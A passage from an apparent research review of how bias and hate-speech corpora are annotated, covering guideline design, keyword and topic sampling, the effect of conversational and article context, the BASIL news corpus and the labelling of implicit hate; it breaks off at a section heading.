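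The definition changed some answers. Participants who saw it wanted to ban 32.6% of the tweets, compared with 17.6% in the other group. In all but 18 of 500 cases, they gave the same answer to whether a tweet was hate speech and whether it should be banned. Ross and colleagues conclude that these participants aligned their own opinions with the definition. The definition's source may have contributed, because it came from Twitter's rules on what users may not post, so a ban is the natural consequence. Participants called 32.6% of the tweets hate speech with the definition and 40.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance in such a small study.

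Twitter's rule prohibited promoting violence against people, or attacking or threatening them, on the basis of characteristics such as ethnicity or religion. Ross and colleagues give the sentence "the refugees will live off our money" as an example of a generalisation that may or may not be hate speech. Annotators can't tell from the rule whether it is an attack, so they have to decide for themselves. The long definitions in the 2026 experiment had the same weakness, because they gave more examples of clear bias but no borderline cases and no examples of what doesn't count. Alpha was 0.40 with the long definitions and 0.35 with the short ones.

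### Asking for a view or imposing one

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) argues that corpus makers should decide in advance whether they want to know what annotators think. A descriptive guideline invites annotators to give their own view, while a prescriptive one asks them to apply the makers' written view, whether or not they share it.

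For the invented sentence about the rent bill and the landlords' donations, a descriptive guideline might ask annotators, "Do you find this sentence slanted?" A prescriptive guideline might tell them to mark any sentence that mentions a donation next to a decision without evidence that the two are connected. Annotators could follow that rule even if they considered the sentence fair.

To compare the two approaches, the researchers randomly assigned 60 crowd workers in the UK to three groups of 20. All the workers labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not, but the groups had different instructions.

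| Group | What annotators had to decide | Agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Whether they personally felt that the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | Whether the post was abusive and aimed at a protected group | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Prescriptive | Whether the post met the criteria in a detailed guideline | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition worked no better than asking for a personal opinion, and the two groups didn't differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. Only the detailed guideline made a difference. This fits the result of Ross and colleagues and helps explain why length hardly mattered in the 2026 experiment. Extra words probably raise agreement when they settle cases that annotators would otherwise decide differently, and the long definitions in that experiment only elaborated on clear cases.

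To provoke disagreement, Röttger and colleagues picked only tweets on which three earlier annotators had split two to one, so the sample wasn't typical. The experiment also doesn't show which parts of the detailed guideline helped. The kappa of 0.78 shows only that untrained people can apply someone else's view quite consistently.

A descriptive corpus works like a survey, so its makers have to decide whose views they want to represent and then recruit enough of those people, which may take dozens or even hundreds of annotators per text. Röttger and colleagues cite one project that had 641 people rate toxicity, but only for 15 posts. Mistakes are also hard to tell from differences of opinion when no answer is officially right. A single gold label would discard the variety of views that the makers set out to collect.

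Prescriptive guidelines suit people who need a classifier to behave in a particular way, such as a social media company enforcing its own policy. Disagreement between annotators is then useful because it means that an annotator misapplied the guideline or that the guideline has a gap. Outsiders can also read the guideline and object to it. However, writing it takes knowledge of the subject and of the texts, and annotators need time to learn it. The guidelines for Facebook's moderators ran to 300 pages in 2021. Gaps always remain, and annotators fill them with their own judgement. The makers must also choose whose view to impose, and can easily overlook the views of the people whom biased texts are about.

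Writing detailed rules with annotators can lead to a simpler scheme than intended. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) at first used separate labels for explicitly and implicitly ableist language about autistic people. The annotators struggled to tell ableist from anti-autistic speech, and they mostly disagreed about the speaker's intent and how explicit the speech was. Some also gave more weight to a text's impact when judging implicit cases. The annotators eventually helped design a yes-or-no label centred on the targeted group's identity. This was probably sensible, but the new label doesn't separate implicit from explicit bias, so it can't show how well a classifier detects each.

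Many corpora don't follow either approach consistently. Röttger and colleagues reviewed 11 datasets of hateful and abusive language and found that only five were clearly descriptive or clearly prescriptive. One of the others gave annotators 11 criteria for hate speech, which looks prescriptive, but one criterion was the use of a "problematic" hashtag. If two annotators disagree about whether a hashtag is problematic, nobody can tell whether one of them made a mistake. The 2026 news experiment also mixed the two approaches, because participants received a fixed definition and then rated a statement that began "In my opinion". This may have contributed to the low agreement.

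With a prescriptive guideline, the makers can also ask annotators to record which rule they applied to each text. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes this because labelling otherwise loses the connection between rules and texts. For example, two annotators might both mark the sentence about the landlords as biased, one because of the word "lobby" in the article's headline and the other because information about tenants' donations is missing. With only yes-or-no labels, this would count as agreement.

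### Examples that annotators imitate

Most guidelines contain examples, and annotators may learn something narrower from them than the guidelines' writers intended. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied the instructions for 14 datasets that test how well computers understand language. The crowd workers mostly wrote questions, so the study is about writing text rather than labelling it.

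For each dataset, the researchers found the most common word pattern in the instructions' examples and then searched for it in what the workers had written. On average, about 73% of the examples contained the pattern, and so did about 61% of the collected items. In a task about how long events last, all three examples used "how long", and so did 87.6% of the workers' questions, although people can ask about duration in many other ways.

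Similar wording could also come from the task itself, so Parmar and colleagues ran a test with ten participants, who wrote questions for two of the tasks with and without examples in the instructions. The dominant pattern appeared in 68% of the questions about duration when the instructions included examples, and in 38% when they didn't. For the other task, it appeared in 32% and 8%. The sample is small, but both differences are large and go in the same direction.

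The test sets contained the patterns about as often as the training sets, which can make a model look better than it is. On seven of the datasets, the smaller models averaged 56.4 on items with the pattern and 52.4 on items without it. For larger models the gap was 1.4 points. These models are several years old, and newer ones may handle unfamiliar wording better, but a skewed test set would still distort their scores.

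Nobody in the study labelled bias, so it is only a guess that annotators who see three examples of loaded adjectives will start searching for adjectives. The 2026 news experiment is some evidence against a strong effect, because giving three examples instead of one made little difference to the ratings. But those examples all illustrated the same concept, so the experiment didn't test what happens when examples cover only part of a concept. If all the examples in a guideline on bias in general contain loaded words, annotators may well look only for loaded words.

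Adding more examples of the same kind won't prevent this. In five of the datasets that Parmar and colleagues studied, workers used the dominant pattern even more often than the instructions did, and most of these datasets had a relatively large number of examples. Parmar and colleagues recommend varying the examples, for instance by showing each worker a different selection, and checking for repeated patterns while the work is under way.

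### Who is harmed, and how

A definition can be detailed and still not explain what is wrong with the texts it describes. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language-processing systems. They found that 16% gave only vague reasons for studying bias, or none, and that 32% had no apparent ethical concern and often treated bias as a performance problem. Even papers with clear reasons often failed to explain which behaviour was harmful, in what way, to whom and why.

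The papers' methods often didn't fit their stated reasons for studying bias. About a fifth of the papers mentioned unfair access to resources or opportunities, such as jobs, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Some papers used "racial bias" to mean racism expressed in a text, and others used it to mean a system's unfair treatment of the people who wrote the text. Blodgett and colleagues argue that calling something biased is always a value judgement, so researchers should state the values behind it, even if they seem obvious, or they risk measuring what is convenient instead of what matters most.

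The survey left out research on media bias and on measuring social bias in texts, so its percentages don't describe bias corpora, but its recommendation still applies to them. For example, the three kinds of linguistic bias in the 2026 experiment harm different people. A word like "junkies" demeans the people it refers to. "Crushed a mob" may mislead readers about what the police and the crowd did. A sentence that omits the minister makes it harder for voters to hold the minister to account.

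These differences affect how annotators should label difficult cases. Suppose an article quotes a politician who calls people "junkies" and then criticises him for it. The article is probably fine if the harm is misleading readers, but if the harm is demeaning people with an addiction, repeating the word may still do some of that harm. Annotators who know which harm the makers have in mind can decide such a case even if the guideline never mentions quotations.

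One reply is that people will never agree on what is harmful, so waiting for the right definition would mean never building a corpus. Evans and colleagues cite the argument that no definition of bias is objectively correct and that researchers should aim for clarity instead. A narrow definition also lets others repeat the measurement, compare results and find its faults. *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (2022) sets out a protocol in which a new measure of bias has to pass tests of validity and reliability before anyone should trust it.

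Three of the four people who wrote the 2020 critique later co-wrote *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025), which describes how to get from a broad idea to a narrow definition. *Position* uses the example of text that demeans social groups. Researchers first choose the groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They then use research in psychology and linguistics to identify patterns to look for, including comparisons of a group to animals, objects or diseases. Annotators count how often each pattern occurs in a text, and the sum of the counts is the text's score. The researchers write the guideline, choose annotators and run a pilot only after they have settled the definition.

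Wallach and colleagues want to keep the definition separate from the guideline so that people without technical training can join the debate about what to measure. A member of one of the groups might point out that the list contains no slurs. Someone could also object to adding up the counts, because two comparisons to objects would then count for more than one comparison to a disease. An article in which women never speak as experts would score zero, although this counted as a form of gender bias in the 2026 experiment.

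So a narrow definition can meet the demands of Blodgett and colleagues, but only if its makers explain why they chose those patterns and what they left out. Precision doesn't guarantee that a measure works. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) cites a later survey in which Blodgett and others examined tests for stereotypes in language models and collected many badly constructed items that threaten the tests' validity. The tests produced exact scores that anyone could compare, but it was doubtful what those scores measured.

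### What to put in the definition

For somebody who has to write or judge a definition of bias, these findings suggest what it should contain:

- The kind of bias that counts, such as loaded words or omitted facts, and the kinds that don't. The name of the label should match.
- The groups or political sides it covers. *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP* (2021) also recommends naming the language and culture for which a measure is meant.
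- The harm, including who suffers it and why it is a harm. Without this, according to the same paper, it is hard to tell bias from a harmless error.
- Whose judgement the label records. Makers who want annotators' own views should ask for them, and those who want a rule applied shouldn't ask for opinions.
- Whether the writer's intent matters, or only the likely effect on readers.
- Decisions on difficult cases that the makers can foresee, such as quotations, irony and statements that are true but one-sided.
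- Examples and counterexamples for each kind of bias, with enough variety that annotators can't reduce them to a single cue.

Wessel and colleagues recommend publishing the exact definition, since readers can't tell from a category's name which concept it refers to. They also advise people who use language models as annotators to try at least two definitions and report how much the results vary. Corpus makers could do the same with human annotators on a small sample of texts to see how many labels depend on the chosen definition.

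A rule for the slant in the sentence about the landlords might be: "Mark a passage if it reports a fact that makes one side of a dispute look bad and the article leaves out a comparable fact about the other side. Name the missing fact. Do not mark a passage for loaded words, which have a separate question." Naming the missing fact makes each label checkable. But annotators can follow the rule only if they see the whole article and can find out whether the tenants' union gave money too.

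## Choosing the texts and how much context annotators see

Even a good guideline applies only to the texts annotators read. Before labelling starts, corpus makers choose those texts and decide whether annotators see a single sentence, a whole article or several articles about the same event. Either choice can leave a corpus with mostly explicit bias, even if its definition of bias also covers implicit bias.

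### Searching with slurs

Hate speech is rare on large social media platforms, so a random sample contains very little of it. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) drew 240,000 tweets at random from a single day in September 2022. Three annotators labelled every tweet, producing 720,000 labels, but on average only 0.7% of the tweets, or roughly 1,700, were hateful.

Many corpus makers therefore search for posts that contain particular words. Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues did this in *NaijaHate* (2024) for part of a corpus of Nigerian tweets, using 89 words associated with hate and 45 words for frequently targeted groups. About a third of the tweets in this part were hateful. In a random sample of 30,000 tweets, only 0.16% were hateful, and the search would have missed 93.8% of those because they contained none of the words. The 93.8% is a rough figure because it is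 based on about 48 tweets. The missed tweets aren't necessarily subtle, since they may contain insults that weren't on the list.

*Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) compares English hate-speech corpora and reports, where possible, how much of the hateful material in each contained profanity. The table gives its figures for *Social Bias Frames*, for corpora by Founta et al., Davidson et al., Kennedy et al., de Gibert et al., and Waseem and Hovy, and for the paper's own corpus.

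| Corpus | Source of the posts | Profanity among hateful posts |
|---|---|---|
| Founta | Twitter, offensive terms | 73.9% |
| Davidson | Twitter, a public list of hate terms | 69.8% |
| *Social Bias Frames* | Several sources, including joke forums | 28.5% |
| Kennedy | Gab, a largely unmoderated network, at random | 28.2% |
| Waseem and Hovy | Twitter, sexist and racist terms | 17.6% |
| de Gibert | Stormfront, a white-supremacist forum | 7.8% |
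| ElSherief | Twitter accounts of hate groups | 3.2% |

The 3.2% doesn't reflect how hate groups normally write, because ElSherief and colleagues removed tweets with explicit keywords before labelling. The other corpora differ in platform and definition as well as in search method, so the table can't isolate the effect of the search. But the two highest figures come from the corpora that relied on offensive terms.

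A search for slurs also brings in a lot of swearing that attacks nobody. Annotators labeled only 5% of Davidson's tweets "hate", although every search term came from a list of hate terms. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) compares three corpora and finds that the more a corpus depends on such keywords, the smaller its "abuse" class is relative to its "offensive" class.

### Searching by topic

Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, report an apparently opposite result. They measured the share of abusive posts in six corpora that contained at least one word from a lexicon of abusive words. Three corpora were built from a random sample in which the share of abuse was then increased, for instance by adding posts from users blocked for personal attacks, and in these 65% to 77% of abusive posts contained such a word. In the other three, which were built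 by searching for particular topics or words, 33% to 51% did.

Part of the contradiction comes from the Founta corpus, which Wiegand and colleagues count as nearly random and ElSherief and colleagues list under offensive terms. The choice of search words probably explains more of it. Waseem and Hovy searched for terms such as "WomenAgainstFeminism", which turn up arguments about women whether or not anyone swears. A search by topic can therefore find more implicit abuse than a search for slurs.

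But choosing texts by topic also ties the abuse to that topic. Many of Waseem and Hovy's sexist tweets complain about women as football commentators, so words like "football" and "sport" appear almost only in abusive tweets. When Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on the corpus and ran it on 500 other tweets mentioning football or sport, it marked 70% as abusive, although at most about 5% were. In addition, one account wrote 99% of the corpus's racist tweets, and two wrote more than 70% of the sexist ones. A classifier can score well on such a corpus by recognising a subject or a person's style, without learning anything about implicit abuse.

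*Social Bias Frames* has a similar problem. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder (2021) report in *Implicitly Abusive Language* that more than 80% of the dataset's jokes are abusive, and that most of the jokes from Reddit consist of a question and a short answer. Of the posts that mention Jews, 93.8% are abusive. A classifier can therefore usually be right on this dataset by labelling any question followed by a punchline, or any mention of Jews, as abusive.

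In *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Razo and Kübler (2020) drew different samples from the same collection of comments to separate the effect of the sampling method from that of the source. On Wikipedia discussion pages, 64% of the abusive comments in a random sample contained an abusive word, compared with 65% in a sample chosen by topics such as immigration and feminism. In a collection from the commenting platform Civil Comments, the figures were 32% and 39%. The share depended much more on the source than on the sampling method. Razo and Kübler didn't search for slurs, though, so their result doesn't rule out bias from that method.

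The share of explicit abuse also depends heavily on the word list used to measure it, so percentages from different lists are not comparable. For the random Wikipedia sample, the share was 91% with the longest list that Razo and Kübler tried, 80% with a shorter one and 64% with a list that three native speakers had checked. Words from the longest list also appeared in 77% of the harmless comments. For Waseem and Hovy's corpus, the share was 17.6% when ElSherief and colleagues counted profanity and 44.4% when Wiegand and colleagues counted abusive words.

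Nobody knows for certain why explicit abuse dominates the nearly random corpora. Wiegand and colleagues suggest that it may be more common on social media, or that annotators may notice it more easily. If annotators overlook implicit abuse, no change in sampling will get it labeled.

### Combining samples

*NaijaHate* tests a compromise called active learning. Tonneau and colleagues trained a classifier on the tweets they had found with keywords, ran it on 100 million others, and had annotators label 100 of the tweets it rated most likely to be hateful. They added the new labels to the training data and repeated the process 25 times.

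| Sample | Hateful tweets | Hateful tweets without a search word |
|---|---|---|
| Search words | about a third | 7.5% |
| Active learning | about a quarter | 72.5% |
| Random | 0.16% | 93.8% |

Active learning found hateful tweets almost as efficiently as the search, and the tweets it found were far more varied. Because the classifier picks the candidates, this method may still miss kinds of hate that look nothing like its training examples. *ConvAbuse* (2021), a corpus of abuse directed at conversational AI systems, uses another compromise. It groups conversations by the share of their sentences containing listed keywords, from none to a quarter, and samples at random from each group.

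The texts labelled "not abusive" need as much thought as the abusive ones. Wiegand and colleagues recommend adding harmless texts that contain the same words as the abusive ones, such as ordinary tweets about football, so that those words no longer indicate the label. They prefer 1,000 varied posts to 10,000 that repeat a few common expressions.

Nothing substitutes well for a random sample when testing classifiers. The classifiers that Tonneau and colleagues tested in 2024 had an average precision of 40% on existing research corpora and 9.4% on the random tweets. (Average precision is high when a classifier ranks hateful posts above all others.) Part of this drop occurs because hateful posts are rarer in the random sample. Random guessing would score about 0.7% where only 0.7% of posts are hateful, and much more on a corpus with a much larger share of them. But the classifiers also mistook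 offensive tweets for hateful ones, as one would expect from the way researchers had collected the data. Among the 50 tweets they ranked as most hateful for each language or country, 32.3% on average were offensive but not hateful.

News is easier in this respect because slanted sentences are much less rare. About one sentence in five is biased in BASIL, a corpus of political news described later in this section. Its creators could therefore have annotators read whole articles instead of searching for promising sentences, though they still had to choose the articles.

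### Messages without their conversation

Annotators often see a post without the conversation around it. *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli, 2021) tests how much this matters. Crowd workers judged 8,018 tweets from the Founta corpus with the preceding tweets in the thread, and about three months later workers from the same pool judged the same tweets alone. They labelled 18% of the tweets abusive when they saw only the tweet and 10% when they saw the thread. In one tweet, somebody swears while saying they are hanging up, which looks aggressive without the joke it answers.

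Annotators relied much more on swear words when they couldn't see the thread. The correlation between profanity and the label "abusive" was 0.77 for tweets shown alone and 0.39 for tweets shown in context. So even if a corpus contains both kinds of abuse, showing annotators each message alone can produce labels that mostly indicate whether it contains profanity.

Context can also reveal hostility. Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022), in *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, quote the comment "A brick is more effective", which annotators found neutral by itself. It was a reply to somebody who wanted to hit a woman in the face with a chair. Yu and colleagues collected labels for 6,846 Reddit comments with and without the preceding comment, and only 57.4% of those labelled as hate in one condition had that label in the other. The paper's text and table differ on which condition that percentage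 is based on. Different people labelled the comments in each condition, so ordinary disagreement accounts for some of the changes.

Sometimes the missing context is a news story. *Detecting Online Hate Speech Using Context Aware Models* (2017) gives the example of a reader who commented, in misspelled Spanish, that without work there is no beer. The comment appeared below an article about work requirements for food stamps, where it implied that Latino immigrants abuse the programme.

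*Toxicity Detection* (2020) reports that context affected the labels of only 5.2% of the comments in a random sample. According to Menini and colleagues, the comparison covered just 250 comments from Wikipedia discussions, so the percentage represents about 13 comments, and annotators saw only the discussion's title and the previous comment. The low figure is still plausible for random comments, since most are harmless with or without context. Yu and colleagues, by contrast, had searched for conversations with hate words, where annotators presumably most need to know who is answering whom. If so, corpus makers who search with slurs have more reason than others to show the conversation.

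Some guidelines ask annotators to imagine the context instead. Davidson's annotators had to think about the setting in which a tweet might appear, and *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) warns that this makes the task more subjective. Two annotators may label the same tweet differently because they imagined different conversations around it.

### Three reports of the same event

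For news, the relevant context includes the rest of the article and what other outlets reported. Fan, White and colleagues built the BASIL dataset to capture both (*In Plain Sight*, 2019). It covers 100 political events from 2010 to 2019, with one article per event from each of Fox News, the New York Times and the Huffington Post. The team picked 16 of the events for being prominent and polarising. For the rest, a program matched similar articles and an annotator chose among the matches.

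Two annotators read the three articles as a set, in random order and without knowing which outlet had published each one. Each annotator marked the spans of text that tended to affect a reader's feelings about one of the main people or groups in the story. They recorded whether the bias was lexical or informational, whom it concerned and whether it was favourable. Then the two compared their markings and agreed on the gold labels. Three people did all the annotation, working in changing pairs.

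The finished corpus has 1,727 spans, of which 72.3% are informational and 27.7% lexical. Both kinds are mostly negative. In one example, Fox News reports that Democratic candidates used petitions for the release of the Mueller report to collect email addresses. Fan and colleagues point out that this detail would be harmless in an article about campaigning but makes the candidates look opportunistic in one about the demand for the report.

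Some of the marked sentences look neutral. Van den Berg and Markert (2020), in *Context in Informational Bias Detection*, quote one about the politician Mike Huckabee: "He was the longest-serving Arkansas governor, from 1996 to 2007." BASIL's annotators marked it as biased because it flatters him in a report on his presidential bid. An annotator who saw only this sentence would have no reason to mark it. But almost half of the informational bias in BASIL is in quotations, and a hostile quotation can be recognisable without the article. Fan and colleagues had no group that read the sentences without the articles, so BASIL doesn't show how many spans such readers would have missed.

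Lexical bias is concentrated in the first quarter of an article, perhaps because outlets want to hook readers, while informational bias is spread throughout. A corpus made from opening paragraphs would therefore overrepresent loaded wording, even if its annotators made no mistakes.

### Agreement in BASIL

Fan and colleagues measured agreement on the spans with an F1 score instead of alpha. They treated one annotator's spans as correct and scored the other's against them, counting any overlap as a match.

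| F1 score | Informational | Lexical |
|---|---|---|
| Between two annotators, before discussion | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| Between one annotator's first markings and the gold labels | 0.70 | 0.56 |

They take the higher scores against the gold labels as a sign that the discussions worked. But these scores would be fairly high even if the discussions hadn't worked, because the gold labels came from the annotators' own markings. Suppose two annotators mark ten passages each, with none in common, and then agree to keep all twenty. The F1 score between them is 0, but each scores 0.67 against the gold labels.

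Before any discussion, the annotators agreed more on informational than on lexical bias, which counts against the claim that people see only loaded words. Fan and colleagues attribute the low lexical score to the small number of lexical spans. Length may also play a part, since informational spans are often whole clauses or sentences, which overlap more easily than single words. For the two annotators who shared the most articles, the scores were 0.37 for informational and 0.12 for lexical bias if any overlap counted. If the spans had to match exactly, the gap was smaller but remained, at 0.21 and 0.09. All of these scores are low, even though the annotators had better conditions than most, with instructions that named both kinds of bias and two other reports to compare each article with.

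The discussions showed that some of the disagreement arose because annotators sometimes marked a policy they disliked as negative bias. For example, a liberal annotator might mark a statement that a politician supports an anti-abortion law, although the politician's own voters would consider it praise. Annotators also disagreed about whether a detail was relevant background or slant. To decide, they checked whether either of the other two articles contained the same detail. If so, it was probably relevant.

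That is a sensible test when outlets differ, but it measures bias only relative to the outlets in the set. If two of the three include a slanted detail, annotators will tend to treat it as background. And because annotators mark passages in the text, they can't mark a fact that an article leaves out.

### The same distinction in Chinese news

Lin, Li and Wong (2023), in *Data-Augmented and Retrieval-Augmented Context Enrichment in Chinese Media Bias Detection*, adapted BASIL's design for Chinese-language reports on COVID-19. They also used 100 sets of three articles, from five outlets in Hong Kong, Taiwan and Singapore, but divided lexical and informational bias into seven narrower types. To label one of these types, omission, annotators first list the parties with a stake in the story, such as officials, citizens and experts, and then check whether an article lacks a party that appears in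 the others. In the paper's example, annotators apply the omission label to a composer's explanation for a song in the two articles that print it, because the third leaves it out.

The sentence counts for BASIL come from Fan and colleagues, from van den Berg and Markert, and from *Sentence-level Media Bias Analysis with Event Relation Graph* (2024).

| | BASIL | Chinese corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 7,977 | 5,012 |
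| With any bias | 20.3% | 59.8% |
| With informational bias | 1,221 | 1,819 |
| With lexical bias | 448 | 2,022 |

Informational bias makes up 72.3% of the bias annotated in BASIL but is slightly less common than lexical bias in the Chinese corpus. This difference may be due more to how the categories were defined than to Chinese journalism. Lin and colleagues count speculation and the author's opinions as lexical bias, and this type alone accounts for 1,318 sentences, whereas BASIL classifies speculation as informational. The Chinese corpus also treats quotations that voice the author's own view as lexical, while BASIL's annotators labelled many quotations as informational. BASIL's proportion therefore can't be generalized to all news.

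For the narrower types, agreement was again higher for informational bias (Cohen's kappa of 0.56) than for lexical bias (0.50), which Lin and colleagues attribute to the larger number of lexical types. A domain expert then checked the labels and made the final decisions. Before labelling, the makers had removed articles containing only objective information, such as updates on case numbers. This saved work, but it also excluded any slant in an outlet's choice of which numbers to publish.

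### What context costs

Two people have to read about 2,200 words, a set of three BASIL articles, to produce some 17 spans. Isolated sentences cost less to label. For *A Multidimensional Dataset Based on Crowdsourcing*, Färber, Burkard and colleagues (2020) had five crowd workers label each of 2,057 news sentences, at a reported total cost of $3,335, or about 32 cents per label. But Spinde and colleagues report that the alpha for this dataset was −0.05, slightly worse than chance. Context doesn't guarantee agreement either. Besides BASIL, the only English news corpus known in 2024 to have sentence labels that take the article into account is by Lim and colleagues, and its average kappa is about zero.

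Corpus makers can reduce annotation costs by having annotators read more text than they label. BASIL's annotators read three articles but often marked only a clause. Wiegand and colleagues recommend labeling such small units because a post may contain both an insult and an implied stereotype, and a classifier trained on one label for the whole post can learn to detect the insult and miss the stereotype. Corpus makers could also collect labels for every sentence on its own and for a random sample with full context, then publish how many labels differ.

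In the example of the landlords' donations, a second outlet's report on the rent bill might mention a donation from the tenants' union, and annotators could then mark its omission from the first report. If neither report mentioned it, annotators would miss the omission unless someone on the project looked up the donations.

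## Getting annotators to recognise implicit bias

More context doesn't help if annotators don't notice what a text suggests. An annotator could read two full reports on the rent bill and still see only a payment and a date in the sentence about the landlords' donations. Researchers have tried several ways of drawing annotators' attention to implied meaning, mostly in studies of hate speech and everyday slights. A few have measured bias without asking anyone whether they perceive it.

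### Why annotators may miss it

Recognising implied bias often requires background knowledge. The tweets that ElSherief and colleagues collected from hate groups and their followers include "Horrors... Disney will be forced into hiring Americans". They interpret it as a sarcastic attack on Disney for supposedly hiring only non-citizens or non-white people, but a reader who doesn't know where it came from could take it for a joke about outsourcing. Other tweets put three pairs of brackets around a word, an antisemitic symbol that people don't understand unless they have seen it explained. Of 100 implicitly hateful tweets that the researchers' best classifier missed, 15 contained coded symbols, another 15 were ironic, and 11 required common knowledge about social norms. Human readers know more than a classifier from 2021 did, but they need the same kinds of knowledge to recognise the bias in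 these tweets.

*Deciphering Implicit Hate* (Botelho, Vidgen and Hale, 2021) describes dog whistles, which are deliberately ambiguous messages that only a receptive audience will recognise as hateful. Its example is the call by right-wing American politicians to "protect the suburbs", which can express racial grievances as concern for the neighbourhood. The writer can always deny the hateful meaning, and even an annotator who recognises it can't cite a specific word as evidence.

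Other biases appear only when texts are compared. Suppose landlords and tenants' unions donate to councillors equally often, but a newspaper mentions the donations in 40 of 50 reports on bills that landlords want and in 5 of 50 on bills that tenants want. This difference is a bias, but each report may be accurate and fair, so an annotator who reads only one is right to call it neutral.

Finally, quick, low-paid tasks encourage annotators to rely on cues they can spot at a glance. In the crowdsourcing study of subtle sexism described below, workers earned 40 cents for a page of ten posts, one of which was a test question to screen out careless workers. The test questions were posts that everybody should find clearly offensive or clearly harmless, and the researchers had found the offensive ones partly by searching for profanity. Such tests catch people who click at random, but somebody who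 reacts only to swear words would pass.

### Labelling the implicit-hate corpus

ElSherief and colleagues tried to overcome some of these problems through their instructions to annotators. They asked whether a tweet attacked people "explicitly or implicitly" because of a characteristic such as race or religion, and had annotators choose between explicit hate, implicit hate and not hate. They warned that implicit hate may be subtle, and illustrated it with a quotation from Lee Atwater, a Republican strategist, on how politicians moved from racial slurs to abstract talk of states' rights and tax cuts. Before starting, annotators had to score at least 90% on a short test of distinguishing explicit from implicit hate and identifying targets that a text didn't name.

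Three crowd workers labelled each tweet. They were unanimous on 45.6% of the tweets and split two to one on about half, and on the remaining 4.7% each chose a different answer. By majority vote, 4,909 tweets were implicit hate, 933 were explicit hate and 13,291 were not hateful. Implicit hate outnumbered explicit hate because the researchers had removed tweets with explicit keywords. Still, untrained people clearly will label implied hate when the form includes and explains that option. The form in the paper shows only the text of the tweet, so the workers apparently did not know who had posted it.

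The researchers then wanted to sort the implicit tweets into six types, including irony, stereotypes and white grievance, which casts the majority as the real victims of racism. Crowd workers reached less than 30% agreement in three trial batches of about 200 tweets. The researchers decided that the categories were too subtle for crowd workers and hired three research assistants. They trained the assistants on seven small batches, resolving disagreements after each. The assistants then labelled the next 150 tweets independently and reached a Fleiss's kappa of 0.61. A second check halfway through the labelling gave 0.55.

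| Category | Kappa, first check | Kappa, halfway |
|---|---|---|
| Threats and intimidation | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Stereotypes and misinformation | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Incitement to violence | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| White grievance | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Not hate | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Inferiority | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Irony | 0.40 | 0.31 |

The figures for rare categories are unreliable. Threats made up only 57 of the 4,153 tweets the assistants sorted, so a sample of 150 would contain about two, and the perfect score for threats means little. Irony had the lowest kappa both times, which is plausible because recognising it requires guessing what the writer really thinks. After the first check, each assistant labelled a separate share of the tweets to save money, so most of the detailed labels each rest on one person's judgement.

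The assistants could also reject a tweet as not hateful. They must have rejected 756 of the 4,909 tweets, or 15%, since 4,153 remained. But they saw only tweets that most workers had already called implicit hate, so the corpus doesn't show how many of the 13,291 "not hate" tweets they would have relabelled as implicit hate. A second stage like this can remove tweets wrongly labelled implicit hate, but it can't recover any that the first stage missed. Giving the assistants a random sample of the "not hate" tweets as well would have made it possible to estimate the number of misses.

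### When implicit hate is easier to agree on

Botelho and colleagues found that annotators agreed more often on whether a tweet was implicitly hateful than on whether it was explicitly hateful, the opposite of what would be expected if people simply saw explicit bias better. They relabelled 5,000 tweets that each combined text with an image, half chosen at random and half found with search terms meant to turn up covert hate. Two annotators labelled each tweet, and everyone in the annotation team had labelled online hate before and had trained for at least four weeks. The annotators first decided whether a tweet was hateful, opposed hate, reclaimed a slur or did none of these. For hateful tweets, they also chose between explicit hate and four implicit strategies, such as coded language or claims presented as facts. The higher agreement on implicit hate doesn't extend to which strategy a tweet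 used.

Botelho and colleagues hadn't expected this result and offer two explanations. The first is that their codebook explained implicit hate at greater length, because they had expected it to cause trouble. The second is that explicit hate can be harder to recognise than it looks, because members of a group sometimes use a slur about themselves, and a tweet often gives few clues to its author's identity. Annotators can therefore spot a slur easily but still have to judge how it is being used. This second explanation fits *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of reclaimed language, which starts from the hypothesis that even people within a targeted community will disagree about texts containing slurs.

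A third possible reason is that almost two thirds of the hateful tweets were implicit, and a common label produces more agreement by chance. The paper gives no separate agreement figures for implicit and explicit hate, so readers can't correct for this. Overall agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.40. The two annotators agreed on only 29% of the hateful tweets before an expert settled the disputes.

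*ParsHate* (2026) found the more familiar pattern of lower agreement on implicit hate. Three native speakers each labelled 10,000 Persian tweets after a pilot phase meant to refine the definitions, particularly those for implicit hate. They also highlighted the shortest passage that justified each hate label. Fleiss's kappa was 0.64 for passages with explicit hate and 0.44 for those with implicit hate. This comparison is more informative than most because the same people labelled both categories under the same guideline, which gave special attention to implicit hate. But highlighting may understate agreement on implicit hate. An implication can arise from the whole tweet and lack the obvious boundaries of a slur, so two annotators who understand it in the same way may mark different words. Kappa was 0.51 on the separate question of whether the hate was implicit, which did not depend on the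 words highlighted.

Together, the two studies suggest that good instructions can narrow the gap, and that how much of it remains depends partly on whether annotators have to point to a place in the text.

### Writing down the implication

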